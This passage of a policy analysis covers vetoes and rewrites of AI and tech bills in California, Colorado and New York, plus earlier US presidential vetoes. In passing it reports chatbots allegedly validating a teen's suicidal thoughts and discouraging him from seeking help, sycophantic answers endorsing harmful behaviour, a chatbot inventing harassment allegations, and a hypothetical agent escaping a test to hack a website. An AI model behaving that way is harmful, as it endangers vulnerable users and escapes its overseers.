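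Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He agreed that employers can misuse these systems, but objected that the notice rules would apply even to businesses using harmless tools and that the restrictions on employers were too broad. He also wanted to see how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a law.

The complaint about notices has some merit, because a worker who is notified about every scheduling program may overlook the notice about software that can recommend dismissal. That is a reason to limit notices to important decisions. It has little bearing on the rule against firing by software alone, which applied only to decisions that matter a great deal to the worker.

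The privacy agency's rules partly overlap with SB 7. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal, among other decisions. Businesses must give notice beforehand and explain on request how they used the software. In many cases they must also let people opt out or appeal to a human. The rules go further on hiring than SB 7, which was mainly about current workers.

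The rules leave out two important parts of the bill, however. An employer can still let software decide to fire someone, as long as it follows the procedures, and the worker has to object to get a human involved. SB 7 would have required human involvement from the start. The rules also don't apply to government employers or most small businesses, because they come from California's consumer privacy law. Separate civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, make clear that employers can be liable when their software discriminates, but a dismissal can be mistaken or arbitrary without being discriminatory.

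Employers do not have to comply with the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions until January 2027, so Newsom's veto left workers to wait more than a year for those rules to apply. Evidence of whether the rules work will take longer, and his successor will have to judge it.

As in Virginia, opponents had a large cost estimate. CalChamber (2025) put the cost of SB 7 at "up to $1 billion" in a headline and at more than $1 billion in the article below it. The estimate dates from June 2025, before legislators finished amending the bill.

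### Colorado, where the governor signed

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, the model for much of HB 2094, in May 2024. The two defined high-risk systems similarly, and only the attorney general could enforce either one. Colorado's law was broader because it also covered access to government services and required developers to summarize their training data, according to IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*.

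Polis attached a statement saying he worried that the law could harm the state's technology companies, and he urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. Opponents in other states cited his concerns. Kovacevich pointed to the statement when he asked Youngkin for a veto, and added that Colorado legislators were already considering rolling back parts of the law.

Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on how to change it, so they postponed it to June 30, 2026, more than two years after Polis signed it.

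The Colorado General Assembly's summary of a later bill describes rules for "automated decision-making technology" used in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. The definition includes software that ranks or scores people or otherwise assists in a decision. A recruiter who chose from a ranked list could therefore be using covered technology, whereas HB 2094 probably would not have covered the software because the recruiter used their own judgment. The bill excludes tools that only summarize information for a person to review, and it requires developers to give deployers information about their systems.

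The main advantage of signing came in later bargaining. Once the strict law was signed, companies that disliked it needed a new bill to change it, which gave them a reason to accept a compromise. Opponents in Virginia, by contrast, could get what they wanted by stopping HB 999.

Through 2025, the law Colorado's governor signed gave job applicants rejected by software no more protection than applicants had in Virginia, because Colorado legislators had postponed it. If Colorado ends up with even a reduced set of duties, its residents will have more protection than Virginia's, and signing the law will have made that easier to achieve.

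## Chatbots and children in California

On October 13, 2025, the day he vetoed SB 7, Newsom also vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. He promised to work on another bill, and he signed one eleven months later. The new law covers more chatbots than the vetoed bill but requires less of the companies that run them.

### What AB 1064 would have banned

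Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, co-sponsored it. The bill first proposed a state board to oversee AI products used by children. According to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the Assembly passed a version by 59 to 12 in June 2025, and Senate amendments in September narrowed the bill to companion chatbots.

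The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1064*, defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a lasting human relationship by doing three things. It remembers past conversations, asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could not have offered one to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

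- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging a child from getting help
- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

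The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. Children harmed by a violation could have sued for their losses and for punitive damages.

The bill's findings cited lawsuits over the suicides of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to them.

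### Whether it amounted to a ban

Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but wrote that the bill's restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely. In his message, which appears in the California Assembly's journal, he promised to work with legislators the following year on a bill that would build on SB 243, a chatbot law he had just signed.

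The words "foreseeably capable" give his objection real support. A chatbot's replies vary, so even a well-designed one will sometimes fail. Suppose it encourages self-harm in one out of every million conversations with minors. Over three million conversations, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 95%.

A company that knew this could hardly call the failure unforeseeable, and the bill's finding that safeguards weaken in long conversations would have made that claim even harder to defend. The item on validation was even harder to satisfy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites a study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did.

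Supporters of the *LEAD for Kids Act* described it as milder than it was. In a fact sheet, they said it restricted companion chatbots "that lack safety guardrails", but it could also have restricted chatbots with good guardrails that were still capable of a listed harm.

However, Newsom overstated how many products the ban would reach. AB 1064 probably would have banned companion features for minors, but it would not have banned chatbots. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it did all three things in the definition, so a company could have kept its chatbot outside the bill by turning off the memory of past conversations for minors. Teenagers could still have used that chatbot for homework and learned how AI works.

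An amendment could have fixed the wording by requiring companies to take reasonable measures against the listed harms. In his message, Newsom neither suggested such an amendment nor adopted the constitutional argument that the bill would violate minors' right to receive information, which CCIA had made in *Floor Alert* (2025), an industry letter against an earlier version.

Two weeks after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18. It was facing several lawsuits, so the threat of liability may have been enough to make the company cut off minors without the bill.

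### What SB 243 did and did not require

Newsom cited SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, as the state's response for now. It requires companies to have a protocol that keeps companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users at risk to crisis services. Companies must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report to the state every year. They must also disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one.

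SB 243 added three duties toward users a company knows are minors. The company must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. In his message, Newsom described the last duty as preventing "sexually explicit material", but it covers only images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, so a written sexual role-play could fall outside it.

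The law did not require companies to find out which users were minors, and it had no rule against encouraging drug use, violence or eating disorders. But it let anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. Newsom therefore accepted private lawsuits over chatbots on the same day he vetoed AB 1064.

### From rival ballot measures to one bill

In California, advocates whose bill is vetoed can take their proposal to the voters. Common Sense Media prepared a ballot measure with new bans on the AI systems children could use, and OpenAI prepared a rival that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters. Each provided that the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail. OpenAI's measure could therefore have defeated the stricter one even if voters approved both.

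On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called this surprising, since OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064. Later that month, the Assembly dropped Newsom's veto of the bill from its agenda without overriding it.

The merged measure needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot. Advocates disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Some told LAist that the company feared a ban in California. Another pointed out that once voters had approved the measure, legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change it, so OpenAI could lock in rules it had helped to write.

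OpenAI decided not to go ahead. On February 12, Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with Encode AI. In March, EPIC (2026) and other groups urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, objecting that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT.

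That month Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks launched two matching bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119. According to the committee analysis, the bills built on the ballot measure's framework. Even opponents preferred legislation to a ballot measure. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a business coalition asked for amendments but called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed the subject's return to the Legislature.

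The Senate gave SB 1119 final approval on August 31 by a vote of 39 to 0. Newsom signed it on September 10 with 12 other bills on children's online safety. Among these, AB 1709 restricts addictive social media features for users under 16, and AB 226 replaces the children's design code that courts had partly blocked. A third lets the state penalize large social media companies up to $1 million per child for negligent harm, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

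### How SB 1119 compares with AB 1064

SB 1119 succeeds AB 1064. Its authors named it "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. The table uses the enacted text from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Provision | AB 1064 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 1119 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those with memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Those capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship |
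| Main standard | Must not be foreseeably capable of listed harms | Company must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct |
| Other duties | None | Risk assessments, crisis protocol, parental controls, time limits, limits on advertising and data use |
| Age rule | From 2027, treat users as children unless reasonably determined otherwise | Use an age signal or another specified check, or protect all users as children |
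| Outside audits | None | First due by 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years |
| Public enforcement | Attorney general; $25,000 per violation | Several public prosecutors; up to $5,000 per child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional |
| Private lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages; emotional harm must be serious |

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. According to the committee analysis, that definition can cover general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so a company can't avoid the law simply by turning off memory. The law requires memory to be off by default for children, though parents can turn it back on. It also blocks push notifications and limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings.

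The change to "reasonable measures" meets Newsom's main objection. A company that tests its chatbot and fixes the problems it finds can defend itself after a rare failure. But a family suing over that failure must now show that the company's precautions were inadequate, whereas AB 1064 would have focused on what the chatbot could do.

The age signal comes from another law Newsom signed in October 2025, which lets parents set up a child's device to send apps the child's age group. Companies then don't have to collect identity documents, but the signal works only if a parent enters the age correctly and the child uses that device.

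When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text of California's chatbot law lets the company either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported the rule without this choice, writing that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The company must try to notify a parent if it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

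Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. This probably exempts many companionship services, such as Replika and Nomi, but not the large general assistants.

SB 1119 also appears to leave a gap in protections for children in early 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, apparently from January 1, but most of the replacement duties begin on July 1. Until then, state law would still require a suicide protocol but not break reminders for children or measures against explicit images.

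### Why the second bill succeeded

Newsom kept his promise. Because he had made it, legislators knew he would sign a chatbot bill for minors if it let minors keep using chatbots. In Cameron's bargaining model, a second bill is more likely to succeed when legislators learn this much from the veto message. But there is little public evidence of what Newsom's office contributed to the text, and the bill's authors took their framework from the ballot measure.

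The threat of that measure probably did more to get OpenAI to negotiate. In 2025 OpenAI could get what it wanted by persuading one governor. A ballot measure would have taken the decision away from him, and a campaign about teenagers' deaths would have been unpleasant for OpenAI to fight. The threat does not explain everything, because OpenAI dropped the measure before the bills were launched and went on to support SB 1119.

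The lawsuits help to explain that continued support, because they made companies less comfortable without a law. They could not by themselves have changed Newsom's mind, since AB 1064's findings had already described two of them. In September 2025, after the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link accounts, turn off memory and receive alerts about a child in acute distress. SB 1119 later required similar features, which were easier for OpenAI to accept because it was already building them. *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the lawyer Kandi Parsons as saying that companies generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements.

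The ballot threat and the lawsuits therefore seem to have done more than the promise to win over OpenAI. The new wording best explains how Newsom could sign without contradicting his veto. The wider industry changed its position less, and in July its main trade associations still opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it.

### Criticism and court challenges

Some child safety advocates wanted a stricter law. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective asked legislators to borrow from a New York bill that built on AB 1064's language. A teachers' union wanted to ban chatbots from simulating friendship or affection with children. Legislators added narrower rules against chatbots simulating romantic interest or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, but the law still allows a chatbot to act like a friend.

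Industry groups thought the bill was too detailed and came too soon. TechNet, a trade association, argued that it was too early to judge SB 243, which was only starting to take effect. It also objected to applying the same time limits to companion apps and to a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The second objection still applies to the enacted law. A student who reaches the two-hour limit needs a parent with a linked account to lift it, so teenagers whose parents are not involved will have the least access. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned that a ban on "excessive" sycophancy was too vague and might violate free speech. Legislators replaced the term with excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is barely more precise.

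The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized AB 1709, the social media law, on free speech grounds, arguing that it defined addictive features so broadly that it would effectively ban social media for children under 16. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 for much the same reason. Both measures let a company keep young users if it changed its product, so his worry about indirect bans does not explain why he signed AB 1709 after vetoing AB 1064.

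Meta, TikTok and Google have sued in federal court to block AB 1709 before it takes effect in January 2027 (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). They argue that AB 1709 violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post (Law360, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*).

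No challenge to SB 1119 had been reported by early December 2026. Section 230 would probably be a weaker defense for chatbot companies, because their own systems write the replies. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects those replies. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's free speech defense and let a lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could decide the question.

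## New York: rewriting bills instead of vetoing them

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, often gets the changes she wants by agreeing on them with legislators before she signs a bill. In California, by contrast, legislators had to pass a second chatbot bill after Newsom vetoed the first. Hochul negotiated changes this way in December 2025 to the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI. On the same day she vetoed a bill on health data, and in November 2026 she vetoed one that would have required AI systems to warn users about errors.

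### How a chapter amendment works

New York's legislature finishes most of its work in early June, but it can deliver a bill to the governor months after passing it, and her deadline for acting starts on delivery. Legislators passed more than 750 bills in 2026, according to Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that Governor Hochul called up 61 bills in November and about two weeks later had signed 40 and vetoed 21.

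The delay gives her time to negotiate, in four steps:

1. The governor's staff mark up the bill and send the edits, known as a "redline", to its sponsors.
2. The two sides bargain, knowing that she can veto the bill if they fail to agree.
3. If they do agree, she signs the original bill unchanged and describes the agreement in an approval memo.
4. In the next session, legislators pass a chapter amendment containing the agreed changes, and she signs that too. (Each signed bill becomes a numbered "chapter" of the year's laws.)

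The governor takes a risk at the third step, because the original bill is now law and legislators could keep it by refusing to pass the amendment. If they did, she would have little reason to trust them the following year, when hundreds more of their bills would need her signature.

This procedure also lets the governor, rather than the legislature, make the offer. In the earlier example, with existing law at 2, a legislature that wanted 9 could get 6 from a governor who wanted 4. With a redline, the governor can offer 4 and threaten to veto anything else. Legislators who want 9 will accept, since 4 is better for them than 2. They can get more only if they can override her, or if she would find a veto embarrassing.

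### The RAISE Act as passed

In June 2025 legislators passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), a bill by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The bill resembled California's SB 1047 and used the same thresholds. It left out SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements but kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

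The RAISE Act also closed a gap in SB 1047 by covering small models trained to imitate large ones, if the computing for the small model cost more than $5 million. This technique, called knowledge distillation, can reproduce much of a large model's ability at far lower cost.

Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. By late June, technology groups were asking Hochul for a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025), which predicted that she might ask for changes instead.

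### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul's redline crossed out the whole bill. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the new text copied SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, almost word for word. According to The American Prospect, it dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Legislators thought the California law was too weak to accept, and City & State (2025) described the talks as an apparent stalemate.

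Hochul and legislators settled on California's text with a few changes to strengthen it, and she signed the original bill on December 19, 2025. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27. The table compares the bill they passed in June 2025 with the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

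| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, plus distilled copies costing more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning |
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
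| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Protocol published before release, with appropriate safeguards in place | Published framework that the developer must follow |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
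| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signature | January 1, 2027 |

The legislature kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. It also kept a higher penalty for repeat violations, though the penalties for first and repeat violations both fell by 90%. But the amendment narrowed the definition of an incident, so the deadline covers fewer events. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report a model that acted on its own in a way that showed a greater risk of critical harm. The amended law copies SB 53's injury requirement, so a developer might not have to report an agent that escaped from a test and hacked a website.

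Unlike the June bill and SB 53, the amendment also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must pay the office's running costs and file a statement with it every two years naming their major owners. More important, the office can require further reports and publications by rule, without a new law. It can't use that power to restore the ban on dangerous releases, but it could ask for more information about escapes.

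Hochul had a point about specificity. The June bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards", so a developer could not be sure what would satisfy a court. The amendment is clearer about paperwork, listing ten subjects a framework must cover, but it deleted the vague ban. If vagueness had been the only problem, Hochul could have asked for a definition or let the new office write one.

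The original act was due to take effect on March 19, which was 90 days after the governor signed it. Eight days later, on March 27, she signed the amendment postponing it. The stronger version therefore seems to have been formally in force for about a week, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

### The health privacy veto

On December 19, Hochul vetoed the New York Health Information Privacy Act. It would have covered health data that falls outside the federal privacy law for doctors and insurers, such as records from fitness trackers and period-tracking apps. The bill would have barred companies from selling the data, and Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions* (2025) reports that they would have had to wait at least 24 hours before asking for consent to collect it. The delay was presumably meant to stop people from agreeing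 just to get past a sign-up screen.

In her veto memo, Hochul called the bill well-intentioned but said its broad scope created "potentially significant uncertainty about the information subject to regulation", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*. Ballard Spahr's *New York Governor Vetoes NY Health Privacy Act* notes that the bill's scope included employee records, data held by financial institutions, and data from which hospitals had already removed identifying details under federal rules.

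The bill would also have protected anyone physically present in New York. Inside Privacy's *New York Governor Vetoes Restrictive Health Privacy Law* questioned how this would apply to a company that does not track its users' precise location. The company would have had to either start tracking them, which would have conflicted with the bill's purpose, or treat every user as if they were in New York. But a law limited to residents would have excluded women who travel to New York for abortions because their own states ban them, and they were among the people the sponsors most wanted to protect. The NYCLU's *Gov. Hochul Signs Shield Law, Vetoes Integral Hospital Transparency and Health Data* accused Hochul of putting technology companies and "hostile government entities" ahead of such patients.

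Legislators passed the health bill in January 2025, five months before the RAISE Act, and Washington and Nevada both had health privacy laws that the governor could have proposed instead. So neither a lack of time nor the lack of a model from another state explains why she vetoed the health bill but rewrote the RAISE Act.

The sponsors, Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal, introduced a new bill, S9269, on February 20, 2026. They had removed language that business groups had long opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026). The legislature passed it that session. On July 1, ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobbying group, asked Hochul to veto this bill too. It is unclear whether she had acted on it by early December.

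### The AI warning bill

Assembly Bill 3411, which was only 30 lines long, would have required anyone who owns, licenses or operates a generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output "may be inaccurate". In 2024, Meta's chatbot had generated false sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators, including the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez.

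The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously in March 2026, and Hochul vetoed it on November 20. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quotes her objection to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that applied to every system "regardless of context". She added that the bill would cover artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and so might violate free speech rights.

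Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had made the constitutional argument to her. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied on the bill, which suggests that film companies worried about their own use of AI. The American Fintech Council's *NY AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* argued that a blanket warning would confuse people if added to existing rules for banks and health care. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, complained of unclear definitions. The requirement quoted in its letter, to warn that output may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", apparently comes from an earlier draft, since descriptions of the final bill mention only inaccuracy.

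The bill would have changed little for the best-known chatbots. ChatGPT already shows such a notice. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company X, has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type their questions. Moving it to that screen would take almost no effort, but it may also do little good, because people stop noticing a warning that is always there.

The complaint about a single rule for every system is fair. A notice about accuracy makes sense beside an answer on tax law but is pointless on a program for drawing dragons. Legislators could have fixed this by covering only systems that answer questions or present information as fact, and they had eight months between the vote and the veto to do it. Vanel said he thought he had already worked out flexible wording with the industry. He hopes to compromise with Hochul in 2027 and said he can talk to her if they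 disagree only about "the how".

### Whether the warning would violate free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things, but it gives states more freedom to require commercial disclosures. The main case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

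Lower courts have applied this test to rules with purposes other than preventing deception. In 2009 the federal appeals court that covers New York used it to uphold New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts.

The Supreme Court was stricter in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients about free and low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centers, which in some places would have had to appear in as many as 13 languages, because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it. But the Court said it was not questioning ordinary factual disclosures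 about commercial products.

A notice on a chatbot would probably pass these tests. It describes the company's own product, and the companies agree it is true. It takes one line, and the false allegations against the legislators show the problem is real. CCIA's version would have been easier to attack because whether an answer is "inappropriate" is a matter of opinion.

The companies' best reply is that a chatbot is more like a publication than a product. New York could not make a newspaper print "this may be inaccurate" on every page, even though it would be true. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers get the same protection as a newspaper's articles. If they do, courts might subject the notice to a much stricter test than *Zauderer*.

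Hochul's concern about art is stronger for video games than for films. The notice would have appeared on the AI system's interface, so an animator using the system would have seen it but a cinema audience would not. In a game whose characters use AI to improvise dialogue, players would have seen the notice even though they already knew the characters were fictional. A court could block the law for games while leaving it in place for chatbots. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a court can strike down a whole law on free speech grounds only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

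The free speech objection was therefore a good reason to narrow the bill but a weak reason to reject it. Hochul has also accepted other compelled disclosures. The RAISE Act makes developers publish their safety plans, and in December 2025 she signed a law requiring warnings on social media platforms with addictive features. The dangers of social media are more disputed than the fact that chatbots make mistakes. Four days after vetoing A3411, she signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots, according to *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard and Campbell, 2026). A product ban raises different legal questions from a required notice, but it is much more restrictive.

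### Private rewrites and public vetoes

New York's method produced a final text on frontier AI faster than California's did. Hochul signed the RAISE amendment nine months after legislators passed the original bill, while SB 53 became law 13 months after California's legislators passed SB 1047. But New York's duties will not start until January 2027, about 18 months after the original bill passed, while California's started 16 months after SB 1047 passed.

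A rewrite is also harder for the public to follow than a veto. Nearly everything known about Hochul's first offer came from leaks, and her approval memo contained only a brief objection to the bill. Legislators published the chapter amendment and voted on it in the usual way, but they had already made the deal. A legislator could take credit for a strong bill in June and vote to replace it in March, when fewer people were watching. After the veto of A3411, by contrast, Vanel knew which objections to answer, and outsiders could check them against the law.

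A rewrite usually preserves more of a bill than a veto does, at least at first. New York has a frontier AI law but no notice requirement for chatbots. The difference may be small in the long run. California's veto and New York's rewrite led to nearly the same law, though New York's is slightly stricter on deadlines and repeat violations. This was partly because Hochul could copy SB 53, which California had spent a year writing after its veto. Without it, she would have had to draft her own version or find another basis for a deal.

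### The data center bill

Hochul also had the option of acting alone on the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which legislators passed on June 4, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*, the bill would stop the state's environmental agency for one year from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, with exceptions such as projects already under construction. It would also make data centers pay essentially all the costs they add to the electricity system, and set requirements for renewable power and benefits to local communities.

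On July 14 Hochul ordered her own one-year pause on the largest data centers. The order is less restrictive than the bill, according to the Post-Journal's *Hochul to sign less restrictive data center delay* (2026). She made the order a major part of her successful reelection campaign. It also weakened the case for the bill, much as California's DMV rules weakened the case for a law on driverless trucks, because she could say that the state had already acted. However, she can withdraw the order without the legislature, which she would need to repeal a law.

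As of December 2, the bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk, and supporters were rallying for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). Hochul has until the end of the year to decide. A chapter amendment is a likely compromise, and Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, said during the June debate that she expected one. The pause would start when Hochul signed the bill, so a signature in late December would extend the freeze from July to December 2027.

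The bill passed with enough votes to override a veto. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, and an override takes 42 votes in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly. But if she vetoes it, legislators would have to return to Albany, lose no more than two supporters in either chamber, and finish before their term ends on December 31.

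## Presidential vetoes and federal preemption

Presidents have rarely faced a decision like Hochul's on data centers, because Congress seldom passes bills meant mainly to make a technology safer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A president who dislikes such bills can usually let them fail in Congress.

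The presidential vetoes closest to this subject were of bills on appliance efficiency, advertising to children, lawsuits over defective products, and defense, the last of which included an AI law. Since 2025, President Trump has opposed AI rules by other means, including executive orders, lawsuits, and support for federal preemption of state laws.

### Reagan and the appliance standards

On November 1, 1986, President Ronald Reagan pocket-vetoed a bill that would have set minimum energy efficiency standards for home appliances. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he wrote that the bill "intrudes unduly on the free market" and would cost appliance buyers an extra $1.4 billion a year. He argued that poorer families would suffer most because the cheapest models would disappear. He also objected to the bill's schedule of 19 rulemakings over 20 years.

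Reagan gave no figure for what buyers would save on electricity, so his estimate of the extra cost could not show that they would lose money overall. LCV, an environmental group that scores legislators' votes, cites an estimate of up to $28 billion in savings on utility bills, equal to 20 years of the extra cost Reagan predicted. That estimate does not prove that buyers would have saved money overall, because it came from a group that promotes efficiency and LCV does not give the period it covers.

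Reagan also argued that existing authority was enough, since the law already required the Department of Energy to consider standards. But his department had used that process to decide against standards for most of the appliances it examined, and a federal appeals court had thrown out those decisions in 1985. His objection that the bill intruded on the states was also weak because, as he noted in the same statement, any standards the department set under existing law would preempt state law too.

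Congress passed a new version early in 1987, and Reagan signed it that March. LCV records the Senate's 89 to 6 vote as an attempt to override the veto, but Congress can't override a pocket veto, so the senators were voting on a new bill. In the 1987 law, as in the vetoed bill, Congress set specific initial standards itself and scheduled rulemakings to update them. The department could tighten a standard only if the change was technologically feasible and economically justified, the two tests that Reagan had accused the first bill of ignoring.

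Most of Reagan's objections therefore also applied to the law he signed. Changes in the text probably mattered less to his decision than the circumstances in Congress. It was back in session, so he could no longer use a pocket veto, and 89 senators supported the bill, far more than an override required.

### Free speech and children's television

Reagan used another pocket veto on November 5, 1988, against a bill on children's television. The bill would have limited advertising during children's programs to between 10.5 and 12 minutes an hour and required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider, when renewing a station's license, whether the station had served children's educational needs. It had broad support in Congress, but the Justice Department recommended a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress OKs Bill Curbing Ads in Children's TV Shows*.

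Reagan (1988) praised the bill's goals but argued that the license review would violate the First Amendment. He wrote, "No policy concerns can override the requirements of the First Amendment." He predicted that broadcasters would avoid innovative programs if officials might not approve of them. He also thought the advertising limit would backfire by leaving networks with less money for good children's shows.

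That left legislators little to negotiate, and they passed much the same bill two years later. The 1990 version capped advertising at 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays, according to Reason's *Selected Skirmishes* (1991), and it kept the license review. President George H. W. Bush shared Reagan's objections, writing in *Statement on the Children's Television Act of 1990* (1990) that the First Amendment leaves the quality and quantity of programs to "free media responding to the free choices of individual consumers". Yet he let the bill become law without his signature.

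Reason's columnist took this as proof that Bush had no principles. But Congress was still in session, so Bush could not block the bill by leaving it unsigned, and legislators could have tried to override a regular veto. Bush also argued that cable and other new services had weakened the reasoning in *Red Lion* (1969), in which the Supreme Court let the government regulate broadcasters more than newspapers because broadcast frequencies were scarce. A challenge to the law, he argued, might lead the Court to reconsider that reasoning.

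Reagan's worry about officials judging programs had some basis. In 1996 the FCC adopted guidelines calling for three hours of educational programs a week. The Cato Institute's *Regulation in Newspeak* complained that a station that ignored these "guidelines" would have to prove in a full hearing that it had obeyed the law. States that regulate chatbots for children have a harder legal task than the FCC did, because they can't justify their rules by the scarcity of broadcast frequencies.

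### Clinton's veto in the name of safety

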